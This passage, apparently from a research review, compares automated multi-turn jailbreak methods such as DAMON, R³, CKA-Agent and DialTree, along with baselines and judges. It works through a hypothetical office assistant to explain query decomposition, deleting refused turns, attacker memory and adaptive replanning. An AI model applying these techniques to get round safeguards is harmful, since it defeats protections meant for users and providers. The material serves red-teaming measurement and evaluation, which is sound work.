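Each DAMON simulation is a real conversation that uses some of the query budget, because DAMON has no model of the target to simulate against. A Go program can simulate its games entirely inside the computer. In the party example, DAMON used nine messages across five conversations after the first direct question. Zhang and colleagues report that DAMON needed fewer than ten attempts per objective on average, but they count an attempt each time the judge checks for success. An attempt can therefore be a whole conversation for DAMON, while for PAIR it is one message.

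### What the tests of DAMON found

Zhang and colleagues compared DAMON with six other methods on five targets, all now old. They used HarmBench, 50 requests from an older collection called AdvBench, and a third collection, MaliciousInstruct. DAMON had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of target and collection.

The exception was HarmBench with GPT-4o, where ActorAttack, which follows a predefined conversation pattern, reached 84.5% and DAMON 84.0%. ActorAttack trailed DAMON everywhere else. Averaged over the five targets, DAMON's lead was 29 percentage points on AdvBench, 9 on MaliciousInstruct and under 5 on HarmBench, so the advantage of search over a predefined pattern depended heavily on the choice of requests. The other methods all ran with their default settings, so they did not all get the same number of messages.

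Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of DAMON and repeated the HarmBench test. One version could split the objective only once, so it could not split a refused sub-question again. The other used a single way of splitting throughout.

| Target | Full DAMON | No repeated splitting | No varied splitting | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
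| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Removing either part lowered the score by 15.5 points on GPT-4o, but by only 1 and 5 points on Qwen2.5. One explanation is that a target with weaker safeguards often answers the first split, which leaves little to search for, but the experiment does not test this.

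The evidence for varied splitting is stronger than the evidence for repeated splitting. The version limited to one way of splitting still generated six candidates at each step, and Zhang and colleagues reported whichever way worked best, which favours that version. The version without repeated splitting had to stop after one round, so some of its drop in success may come from having fewer tries.

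In these experiments, GPT-4o scored the conversations during the search and also decided at the end whether the attack had succeeded, which it did only if the score was 5, the maximum. A search that continues until the judge reports success will sometimes stop at a conversation the judge wrongly accepted. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of failed conversations, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten failed conversations is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Real judges can have higher error rates. *Tree of Attacks* reports a false positive rate of 13% for its own judge, GPT-4.

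To check the automated judge, three students read the results for 20 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the target and decided each case by majority vote. They accepted 17 of DAMON's 20 results (85%), close to the automated figure. They accepted 15 for ActorAttack, 11 for TAP and 8 for PAIR. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of DAMON's successes. But with only 20 cases, DAMON's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, and the two-case difference between DAMON and ActorAttack could easily be due to chance. The students checked only whether each answer was harmful and addressed the request, not whether it would be useful.

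Three common defences had limited effect. The attack's average success rate over the five targets was 86.0% without a defence, 85.8% with a guardrail and 80.0% with a filter for unusual wording. Paraphrasing, in which a program rewrites each message before the target receives it, reduced the rate most, to 71.0%. Zhang and colleagues think paraphrasing breaks the links between one question and the next.

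### How much of the conversation and the search matters

If those links matter, DAMON's questions should do worse outside their original conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sending the questions with no earlier conversation, after a random conversation on an unrelated subject, and after the original one. Success fell substantially when there was no earlier conversation. Surprisingly, the random conversation worked better than none. At least part of the effect therefore comes from having any earlier conversation at all, rather than from the search.

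In a newer experiment, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of the history an attack needs. They took attacks that had already run, removed questions from the beginning and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the target wrote fresh answers. They looked for the shortest ending that still reached about the same score. Among 111 successful five-question attacks by the X-Teaming method, that ending contained 51% of the questions on average. This fits with the DAMON result, since removing half of a conversation is different from removing all of it. The attacker may still have needed the answers to the early questions to work out what to ask later.

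The same experiment compared continuing a failed attack with going back to an earlier point in the conversation, much as tree search returns to an earlier node. Wei, Lee and Erichson gave failed five-turn attacks five more turns against six targets, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate by 8.8 points on average. Going back to the highest-scoring point raised it by 10.5 points, and going back with only the necessary part of the history raised it by 17.4. For a second method, ActorBreaker, continuing and going back with the full history each raised the success rate by 14.2 points, while going back with the shortened history raised it by 19.2.

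Returning to the best node therefore helped little by itself. Dropping old questions helped more, and DAMON's nodes keep every answered question. However, an attacker has to replay parts of the conversation to find the shortened history, which sends the target more messages.

None of DAMON's reduced versions replaced the selection rule with something simpler, such as a random choice, so we can't tell from its tests what the rule contributes. Jao and Lampinen made that comparison for a different kind of tree search. Their baseline was Petri, a widely used auditing tool in which the auditor model itself controls when to give up on a conversation and go back. Their method, beam search, runs several conversations at once, tries more than one next question in each, and keeps a fixed number of the resulting conversations. They gave both methods the same number of tokens (the units of text that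 a model processes) and tested 18 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery and blackmail, on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. They scored each audit by the highest rating, from 0 to 1, that a judge gave at any point in it.

Beam search that kept conversations at random beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on each of the others. Choosing them with a trained estimate of their value added another 0.06 to 0.10, so most of the improvement came from having several branches. However, counting only the highest score may favour a method that tries many branches, and even the random version chose among questions written by a strong auditor model. The audits also looked for unwanted behaviour in general, so branching and selection could contribute in different proportions when the attacker must split a forbidden objective into parts.

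The trained estimate in that experiment was a simple linear formula that Jao and Lampinen fitted to predict the judge's future scores from the target's internal signals. It ranked conversations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per audit to do so. The formula requires access to the internal signals, so a developer can use it to test its own model, but an outside attacker cannot use it on a closed one.

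### Using trees to train an attacker

When every branch is a real conversation, tree search sends many messages, and a provider may block a customer who sends too many suspicious ones. Later work moves the search into training, where the attacker model explores a tree against a target that its trainers control. After training, the attacker holds ordinary conversations without branching.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to train an attacker model, in a method called DialTree (first called DialTree-RPO). At each turn in training, the attacker writes several possible next questions, each starting its own branch. A guard model checks the branches, and each whole conversation earns a reward of 1 if it led to a harmful answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write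 questions like those in the successful branches. Since many branches share the same beginning, comparing their rewards shows which next question changed the outcome.

The trained attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 HarmBench objectives across 12 targets, with five turns per conversation. The best earlier method in the comparison, X-Teaming, averaged about 37%. DialTree's attacker had trained against only one Llama model, with a billion parameters, yet it reached 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet, where no other method exceeded 26%. Guo and colleagues also avoided a weakness of the DAMON tests by using the guard model for training rewards and GPT-4o to judge the final results, so the attacker could not learn to exploit the final judge's errors.

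The trees account for only part of this success. In a smaller experiment with three targets, training with trees gave an average success rate of 76.2%, 9.8 points higher than training on separate conversations. Pruning made a bigger difference and, as in TAP, extra branches helped only when the bad ones were removed. When Guo and colleagues kept the trees but stopped removing malformed and off-topic branches, the average fell to 51.2%, well below the 66.4% achieved without trees.

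An attacker trained in this way does not always work as well on new targets. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI used it to make its own models more robust. Attacks from an early training run often stopped working when OpenAI tried them on other defenders, because the attacker had found different weaknesses in different models.

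## What the attacker model learns from a refusal

A refusal uses up one message of the attacker's budget, but the attacker may learn from it, because the reply shows which question went too far and sometimes why. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Multi-turn attacks, which run over several messages, usually succeed more often than single-message attacks, but this could be because the attacker model learns from each refusal or simply because it gets more tries.

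### Six responses to a refusal

If the office assistant lists the June bookings for the large meeting room and then refuses to say which one is for the manager's surprise party, the attacker model has six options.

| Response | Next step | What it uses from the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Send the same question again | Nothing |
| Reword | Ask the same thing more politely | The last wording failed |
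| Go back | Delete the refused question and continue from the list of bookings | This question failed, but the earlier ones did not |
| Split | Ask on which of the booked days the caterer is coming | The question was too direct, but may be close to the secret |
| Change branch | Drop the bookings and ask about staff leave | This line of questions looks blocked |
| Stop | Spend the remaining messages on another secret | More messages are unlikely to help |

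A program using a model through its developer's interface can usually go back to an earlier point in a conversation, because it can choose which earlier messages to send with a new one. The attacker model can still keep a note of the omitted messages. DAMON combines going back with splitting the query.

How much the attacker model can learn also depends on how specific the refusal is. "I can't help with that" reveals only that the question failed. If the assistant says it can't discuss the party but offers to book a room, its reply also reveals that it connected the question with the party and that it will still discuss room bookings.

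A tester could check whether an attacker uses this extra information by replacing the real refusal with a differently worded one. If the attacker's next message stays the same, the attacker is responding only to the fact that it failed. A method that rewords its question at random would behave this way, even though its messages differ from one attempt to the next.

### The resampling baseline

Trying again can work because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

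$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose the office assistant gives away the party date in one out of ten new conversations. An attacker that sends the same question ten times, learning nothing from the refusals, has a 65% chance of getting the date, and a 96% chance after 30 tries. A more elaborate method that gets the date 60% of the time with ten messages does slightly worse than repetition.

The *resampling baseline* is the probability that a single-message attempt succeeds at least once when the tester repeats it as many times as the compared method queries the target. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

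They also ran such a test on Llama 2 7B, a small, now old model. They sent it 50 undisguised harmful requests, 100 times each, at an ordinary randomness setting. When they sent each request only once, none of their three judges recorded a success. After 100 tries, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, and a judge that used the StrongREJECT formula counted 25. One researcher's informal reading put the rate at about 42%. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent, which explains part of the difference between the judges.

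*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared published jailbreaks with repeating the plain request. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries per request, and reported a success rate of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 requests to the same model without any jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness set very high, and reached a success rate of 83%.

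The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Many of the 160 requests were also hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which probably raised the rates for both repetition and jailbreaks. Still, the result shows that a method can look sophisticated and do no better than repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher baseline, in which the tester randomly changes the message before each try.

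### Why testers have to run the baseline

Putting the success rate of a single try into the formula would avoid these extra queries, but the resulting estimate can be misleading, as the results in *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) show. Its attacker model reads each failed answer and writes a follow-up message. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 35% of objectives when it could send one message and on 86% when it could send up to five. The paper attributes the improvement to adaptation but does not compare it with sending five separate first messages.

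With $p = 0.35$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives 88%. This is slightly more than AutoAdv achieved, and suggests that its feedback was worth nothing. But the calculation assumes that every objective is equally hard. An average of 35% can hide very different mixtures of easy and hard objectives:

| Success rate of a single try | At least one success in five tries |
|---|---|
| 35% on every objective | 88% |
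| 60% on half, 10% on the other half | 70% |
| 70% on half, 0% on the other half | 50% |
| 100% on 35% of objectives, 0% on the rest | 35% |

If half of AutoAdv's objectives succeeded 70% of the time and the other half never did, repetition would have reached only 50%, and AutoAdv would be 36 points ahead. The correct calculation gives each objective $i$ its own probability $p_i$ and averages the results over all $n$ objectives:

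$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right].$$

For a given average, this is highest when all the $p_i$ are equal, because extra tries add little for an objective that usually succeeds and nothing for one that never does. The 88% is therefore a maximum, and the published average is compatible with values as low as 35%.

Real requests differ in this way. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings for the target's randomness. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. If every request had had a 20% chance, 49 tries would have succeeded at least once on almost all of them under every setting. Instead, the share of requests with at least one success rose as the randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely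 to succeed, but it gave others that had practically no chance a small one, which can be enough for a success in 49 tries.

The Llama 2 test by Nguyen and colleagues is an even simpler example. They measured a single-try success rate of 0%, so the formula predicts 0% after any number of tries. The actual rate after 100 tries was 50% with the StrongREJECT formula.

A tester therefore has to run the baseline with the same target settings, judge and number of queries as the attack. For AutoAdv, the tester would also have to decide whether the baseline repeats AutoAdv's first messages or the plain requests. AutoAdv records which approaches worked on earlier objectives and uses them on later ones, so its first message may already contain lessons from other conversations. Only a baseline that repeats AutoAdv's first messages would keep those lessons.

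### When conversations do no better than repetition

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues argued that repetition explains most of the success of multi-turn attacks. After accounting for what an attacker can learn from refusals, they found automated multi-turn attacks roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn ones. An attacker model can still use a refusal to write a better message and send it in a new conversation, and this doesn't require the target to remember the earlier exchange.

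A small experiment with newer models points in the same direction. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five objectives and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Four conversations succeeded. Three of them succeeded in the first round, before the attacker had any refusal to learn from. The fourth succeeded in the second round, when GPT-5.2 answered after refusing the first message.

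The 12 conversations still running after the first round produced one success in 100 further rounds. If each of those rounds had been a fresh try with the first round's success rate of 20%, about ten of the 12 would have succeeded. One possible reason is that the easy objectives had already dropped out, as in the AutoAdv calculation. Another is that the target still had its own refusals in context and tended to keep refusing. Its answers settled into refusals by rounds six to ten.

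The attacker was also poorly prepared for long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and during development such attackers tended to drift from the objective over several rounds. In three rounds, it refused to write an attack. The experiment, which covered only 15 conversations, shows that long conversations can be unproductive but provides little evidence of what a better attacker could do.

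In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained a small attacker model, Slingshot, to persuade another model to misuse its tools, for example to send out private data. Software checked whether the forbidden action occurred, so success did not depend on a judge's opinion. One version of the attacker could send a single message, and another could use up to three turns. On difficult tasks held out from training, the single-message version's best success rate was 73.1%, and the multi-turn version's was 77.4%.

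These are peaks from two training runs, and much of the four-point difference could be due to chance. The single-message attacker could write longer messages, but it ended up writing short ones. Nellessen and Kachman conclude that one well-chosen message was enough in their setting and that persuasion over several turns added little.

Slingshot learned from refusals before the test began, because its training rewarded it less when the target refused. Against the model it had trained against, the refusal rate fell from 66.8% to 10.0%. For tasks it could solve, the average number of attempts before a success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

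What the attacker learned in training did not always carry over to other models. The single-message version succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, about twice its rate before training. Against GPT-5 Nano, its success rate fell from 2.6% before training to 0.3% after, and GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of the trained version's attempts. Training can replace learning during the conversation when the target is familiar. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker that adapted to GPT-5 Nano's refusals would have done better.

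When conversations do help the attacker, the benefit can be limited to a few kinds of attack. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks in seven categories. At the test's middle levels, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn cases ended in a forbidden payment, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn cases. But 112 of those 130 were in one category and came from one cluster of sessions. In the other six categories combined, 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn cases ended in a forbidden payment. The overall figures make multi-turn attacks look thirteen times as successful, but almost all of the difference came from a single technique.

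Changing strategy is not necessarily better than rerunning the same one. Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo, which always escalates gradually, with X-Teaming, which starts each run with a different strategy from a prepared list. They gave both methods the same rules for improving messages and deciding when to go on. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly. Runs of one good strategy varied enough by chance, and the variety in X-Teaming's list did not make up for its weaker strategies.

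### Remembering a refusal that the target has forgotten

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that refusals are useful to an attacker. In its method, R³, a judge gives each answer a risk score. If the score is not higher than the best so far, the program deletes the question and answer from the target's conversation. The attacker model keeps a short note of what it tried, why it failed and what it could still try.

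In the office example, the assistant refuses to say which booking is for the party. R³ would remove this exchange, so the conversation would end with the list of bookings. The attacker would note that questions mentioning the party fail and questions about bookings still work.

Novikova and colleagues then changed the deletion and the memory separately. Each version had five runs per objective, with up to 20 queries to the target in each run. An objective counted as achieved if any of the five runs succeeded.

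| Version | Failed exchanges stay in the target's conversation | Attacker knows why they failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | No | Yes, from its note | 51.1% |
| Judge's explanation in place of the note | No | Yes, from the judge | 48.3% |
| No memory of failures | No | No | 36.1% |
| No deletion | Yes | Yes, from its note | 35.6% |

The full method scored 15 points higher than the version without memory, with the same number of tries. Memory alone helped little, since the version that kept everything and deleted nothing scored lowest. The attacker needs a record of the refusal, and it helps if the target has none, which is how PAIR already worked.

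These results are averages of two small experiments, one with GPT-4o on HarmBench and one with Llama 3 8B on a set that apparently contains only 15 tasks, since all its success rates are multiples of one fifteenth. One more or one fewer success in that set moves the average by 3.3 points, so the difference between the attacker's note and the judge's explanation could easily be chance. The same judge supplied the explanations and decided which attacks had succeeded, so part of the gain could come from the attacker learning what this judge accepts.

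More importantly, the version without memory is not a resampling baseline. After each deletion, its attacker model gets exactly the same conversation as before, with no record of its earlier attempts. Novikova and colleagues suspect that it often repeats similar questions. Separate single messages could be more varied and might do better than 36%. Novikova and colleagues argue that their results are hard to explain by resampling alone, but leave the comparison with repeated single messages for future work.

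Even with memory, most new attempts failed. In the main experiments, R³ deleted about half of all exchanges, and only 15% to 21% of deletions led directly to an answer with a higher score. Novikova and colleagues describe the method as a limited form of repeated sampling with memory. On this view, the attacker still makes many tries, but learning from refusals gives each one a somewhat better chance.

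### Which turns a successful attack needs

If an attacker makes good use of feedback, its early exchanges should affect the result. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on finished attacks in *Not All Turns Matter*. They removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the last question unchanged and had the target answer it again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of removals made the attack fail.

Some of these changes must be chance, because the target generated a new final answer each time and might have refused even with the full conversation. The 47.1% likely overstates how many exchanges were necessary. Removing one exchange from a failed attack led to a success in 5.9% of cases, and some of these successes could also be due to regenerating the final answer. Deleting a bad exchange rarely rescues an attack if the final question stays the same.

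Wei and colleagues needed only about half of the questions, on average, to replay a successful attack. Of the successful attacks with just two questions, more than half worked with the second question alone, although the attacker may have needed the first exchange to write the second question.

How well an attack survives an early refusal depends on the target. He et al. studied five-turn conversations in which the target refused in the first two turns. The attacker could still recover against Qwen2.5 7B but rarely did against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. An attacker facing a model like gpt-oss-20b probably does better to go back to an earlier turn or start a new conversation than to argue. But the objectives that led to early refusals may also have been the hardest ones, in which case a new conversation would not help much.

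Both groups used their findings to train attackers. The usual training method gives every question in a successful conversation the same credit. He and colleagues gave more credit to exchanges whose removal had hurt the attack, and added a penalty for each question that the target refused. Their attacker's success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than the best comparable method's. Wei and colleagues gave less credit to early questions that the replay had not needed, which raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. An attacker can therefore learn more from the same conversations if its training credits turns according to how useful they were.

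### More detailed feedback from the judge

An attacker can also learn from the judge's assessment of the reply. In PAIR and TAP, the judge gives a single overall score. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first classifies the reply, for example as a plain refusal, a refusal with a safe alternative, or an answer to a harmless reading of the question. It then rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is.

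If the office assistant says the party is in the second half of June, a low overall score from the judge might lead the attacker model to abandon this line of questions. Marking the answer as relevant but not specific would show the attacker model that the approach is working and only the exact day is missing.

Tan and colleagues' method succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 harmful requests across five open models, with ten queries per request. TAP reached 72.6% and PAIR 58.8% with the same attacker model. Two judges that had not guided the attacks scored the results, and the new method had the highest success rate under both. Its lead was smaller on three closed models, where it averaged 54.3% and TAP 48.0%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant of the three, the rates were 19% and 15%.

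The advantage grew when the attacker model was weaker. Against Qwen2.5 7B, replacing the attacker with the older Vicuna 13B reduced TAP's success rate from 76% to 32%, but the new method's only from 86% to 78%. Perhaps a weaker attacker needs the judge's diagnosis of what was wrong with an answer, which a more capable one can infer without help. However, the new method also pursues several lines of attack in parallel, changes strategy when it gets stuck and restarts from the best conversation so far. The comparison with TAP and PAIR doesn't separate the effects of these features from that of the detailed feedback, so the feedback may account for only part of the lead.

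The R³ experiments come closer to testing feedback alone. Two versions differed only in whether the attacker model received the judge's explanation of each failure, and the explanations added about 12 percentage points.

The judge's numerical score was a poorer guide. Novikova and colleagues checked how well it predicted later success on HarmBench and found that it mainly showed whether the target had begun to engage with the request. Once an answer scored above 20 out of 100, later success was two to five times as likely, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed in only 8.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. Very high scores hindered the attack because R³ keeps a new answer only if it beats the best score so far, and almost no answer does after a score of 80 or more. The attacker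 then uses its remaining tries on questions that the program deletes.

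## Fixed plans compared with adaptive plans

An attacker model can use the target's reply just to word its next message, or also to revise the rest of its plan. Several recent papers credit their methods' success to this replanning. However, one trained attacker doesn't use the replies at all and still does better than most attackers that do.

### Three kinds of planning

With a *fixed plan*, the attacker model writes all its questions before sending the first one and does not change them. With a *fixed strategy*, the attacker keeps the same general approach but writes each message in response to the conversation so far. With an *adaptive plan*, the attacker revises the remaining steps based on the target's answers and refusals.

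The notation that Li and colleagues use in their August 2026 review makes the difference precise. It separates the strategy at turn $t$, written $\sigma_t$, from the question $q_t$. Leaving out the element of chance,

$$\sigma_t = \mu(\sigma_{t-1}, H_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \pi(x, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

The function $\mu$ updates the strategy and $\pi$ generates the question. As before, $x$ is the objective and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of questions and answers.

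| Kind of planning | Strategy depends on the history | Next question depends on the history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | No | No |
| Fixed strategy | No | Yes |
| Adaptive plan | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the attacker model plans to ask the office assistant about room bookings, catering orders and staff leave, which together would identify 18 June as the date of the manager's party. The assistant replies that room bookings are confidential. With a fixed plan, the attacker sends the other two questions as written, and the answers leave two possible dates, the 18th and the 30th. With a fixed strategy, it keeps to the same subjects but words its questions in response to the refusal. With an adaptive plan, it can add a step, such as asking on which evenings the cleaners are staying late. If the assistant answers the 18th and the 24th, only the 18th fits all the answers.

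Li and colleagues call attacks that follow a prewritten schedule "fixed-strategy". They divide more adaptive attacks into those that choose a strategy by its numerical score and those in which a language model reads the replies and revises the strategy in words. When they tested one version of each on four targets, success rose with the amount of adaptation, although the more adaptive versions also had more plans to choose from.

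Published labels are a poor guide to what a method does. DAMON's developers describe it as dynamic, but Wei and colleagues, who developed CKA-Agent, call DAMON's attacker a static planner. Both descriptions have some basis, because DAMON reacts to the target's refusals but not to the content of its answers.

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model that writes all its messages before the conversation begins. Li and colleagues list SEMA among the adaptive methods, probably because its training used feedback from a target. They also put Crescendo in that group, although it always escalates gradually. Two reviewers independently classified the 45 attack methods in the review and agreed on 40. One main source of disagreement was whether a method updated its strategy during the attack or only while preparing for it.

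The same method can also be adaptive in one experiment and fixed in another. X-Teaming normally revises a plan that isn't working, but Wei and colleagues switched this feature off in their tests. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran ActorAttack without the component that rewrites its questions, and so classed it as static. A low score for either method in these tests is weak evidence of how its adaptive version would perform.

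### Why a fixed plan might be brittle

Wei and colleagues raise two objections to fixed decompositions. If the target refuses even one sub-question, the attacker cannot work around the refusal and the whole chain fails. The attacker also has to choose the right questions before learning anything from the target, and they argue that an attacker with enough expertise to do that would hardly need the target.

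A short calculation shows why the first objection is attractive. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 0.95. The whole plan then succeeds with a probability of

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Now give the attacker one alternative question for each step, with the same chance of success. A step fails only if both questions fail, which has a probability of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so the plan succeeds with a probability of

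$$(1 - 0.0025)^5 \approx 0.99.$$

The calculation assumes that an alternative is no more likely to fail after the first question has failed. In practice, the same cause may block both. An assistant that treats the room calendar as confidential will probably refuse to list the free afternoons as well as the booked ones. The benefit of alternatives shrinks quickly as this overlap grows:

| Chance that the alternative fails after the first question has failed | Success rate of the five-step plan |
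|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 99% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 77% |

The five steps may not be independent either, which can make a fixed plan less brittle than it looks. If an assistant refuses every question about 5% of its secrets and answers every question about the rest, each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole plan, because the failures all fall on the same secrets. If no two steps ever fail on the same secret, the plan succeeds 75% of the time. A success rate of 95% per step is therefore consistent with anything from 75% to 95% for the plan.

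The other assumption is that every step is necessary. If any four of the five answers are enough, a fixed plan succeeds with a probability of

$$0.95^5 + 5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.98,$$

with no replanning at all. In the office example, the attacker could include the question about the cleaners from the start. Any three of the four answers then identify 18 June, so the plan survives any single refusal.

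A fixed plan can also include all the alternatives, for a total of ten questions instead of five. Under the original assumptions, it reaches the same 99% success rate. An attacker that sends an alternative only after a refusal needs about 5.25 messages on average. In this calculation, adapting saves messages but does not make success more likely, unless the budget is too small for ten questions or the extra questions make the target more likely to refuse.

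A longer list of questions cannot help when the right question depends on an earlier answer. When asked about room bookings, for example, the assistant might mention that large events have moved to a restaurant across the road. An adaptive attacker can then ask about the restaurant, which it had no reason to do before. This is a better argument for replanning than the risk of a refusal, and it is part of what Wei and colleagues mean by their second objection.

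An attacker can know what to ask without knowing the answers, so the claim that an attacker able to write the questions hardly needs the target is too strong. For example, anyone who has been to an office party can guess that it needs a room, food and guests, and can write the three questions without knowing the date. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge may be smaller in technical subjects.

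### CKA-Agent compared with a fixed split

CKA-Agent uses the target's answers to choose its next sub-question. The attacker model writes one follow-up question if the next step is clear, or several if it finds different routes to the objective. It scores each question together with its answer, and gives low scores for refusals and uninformative replies. If the judge rejects the combined answers, CKA-Agent uses the UCT rule to choose an unexplored question and starts another attempt from there.

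Wei and colleagues tested the adaptive method in December 2025 on 288 forbidden objectives, 126 from HarmBench and 162 from StrongREJECT. They chose subject areas that require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They compared it with a fixed-plan method, Srivastav and Zhang's decomposition, which in this test wrote two to five sub-questions in advance. Both methods used the same attacker model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model modified to remove its refusals. The judge sorted the results into refusals, vague answers, partial successes and full successes.

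Across four targets and both collections, the fixed split achieved full success on 76% to 83% of objectives and CKA-Agent on 95% to 99%. CKA-Agent's lead was between 15 and 21 percentage points in every combination. The HarmBench results also include several methods that react to the target's replies but do not split the objective:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
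|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 81.0% | 90.5% | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 84.9% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| ActorBreaker | 33.1% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| X-Teaming, without plan revision | 59.5% | 76.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed split | 79.4% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| CKA-Agent | 96.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 96.0% |

Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the methods that adapted without splitting succeeded on 0% to 10% of objectives, while the fixed split succeeded on 79%. Splitting mattered far more than adapting against both this model and GPT-oss-120B. On the two Gemini models, PAIR and TAP did slightly better than the fixed split. A likely reason is that the Gemini models were easier to persuade with a reworded request, so hiding the objective helped little.

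The fixed split's failures only partly support the idea that refusals break a fixed plan. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed split fell short on 27 of the 126 HarmBench objectives. The judge classed six of these results as refusals, six as vague and 15 as partial successes. A partial success might mean that the target refused a sub-question, that it answered one too briefly, or that the plan left out an important question. An adaptive attacker could respond to any of these problems, but only a refusal would count as a blocked step.

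### Retries, judging and combining

CKA-Agent's lead over the fixed split cannot be credited to replanning alone, because CKA-Agent could make up to five attempts at each objective, whereas the fixed method apparently made one. Wei and colleagues kept all methods' query counts within the same order of magnitude, but one method could still have sent several times as many queries as another.

CKA-Agent typically succeeded on 80% to 95% of objectives at the first attempt. The second attempt added 6 to 12 percentage points, and later ones added less. Between 92% and 95% of all successes came within the first two attempts. If each method had only one attempt, CKA-Agent's range would still be higher than the fixed split's 76% to 83%, but the two would overlap between 80% and 83%.

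A fairer baseline would write a new fixed plan after each failure, without using any of the target's answers. If a fixed plan succeeds 80% of the time and all objectives are equally hard, a second independent plan raises the success rate to $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$, about the same as CKA-Agent's. The real rate would be lower because some objectives are harder than others, as in the AutoAdv calculation. Wei and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is uncertain how much reading the target's answers helps.

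The judge created another difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked CKA-Agent's combined text after each attempt, and the same model produced the main results. Like DAMON, CKA-Agent could therefore stop at a result that the judge had wrongly accepted, whereas the fixed method had no judge telling it when to stop. Wei and colleagues also scored the results with other judges. These are the rates on StrongREJECT with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target:

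| Final judge | Fixed split | CKA-Agent | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, also used during the attack | 81.5% | 96.9% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.2% | 92.0% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% | 93.2% | 7.4 |

CKA-Agent had the highest success rate under all three judges, so its lead did not come only from exploiting one judge's errors. However, the lead was half as large under GPT-5 mini. Some success rates varied between judges by more than the roughly 5% that Wei and colleagues describe. On HarmBench with GPT-oss-120B, CKA-Agent's rate fell from 97.6% under Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.5% under Gemini 2.5 Pro.

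They also asked ten doctoral researchers to grade 40 results. The grades from the five who saw only the objective and the result correlated moderately with the judge's, at 0.52. For the five who also read the judge's explanation, the correlation was 0.90. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, since the graders worked in computing and electrical engineering and many of the objectives came from chemistry or biology. However, people who read a confident explanation may adopt its conclusion, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that the judge was right.

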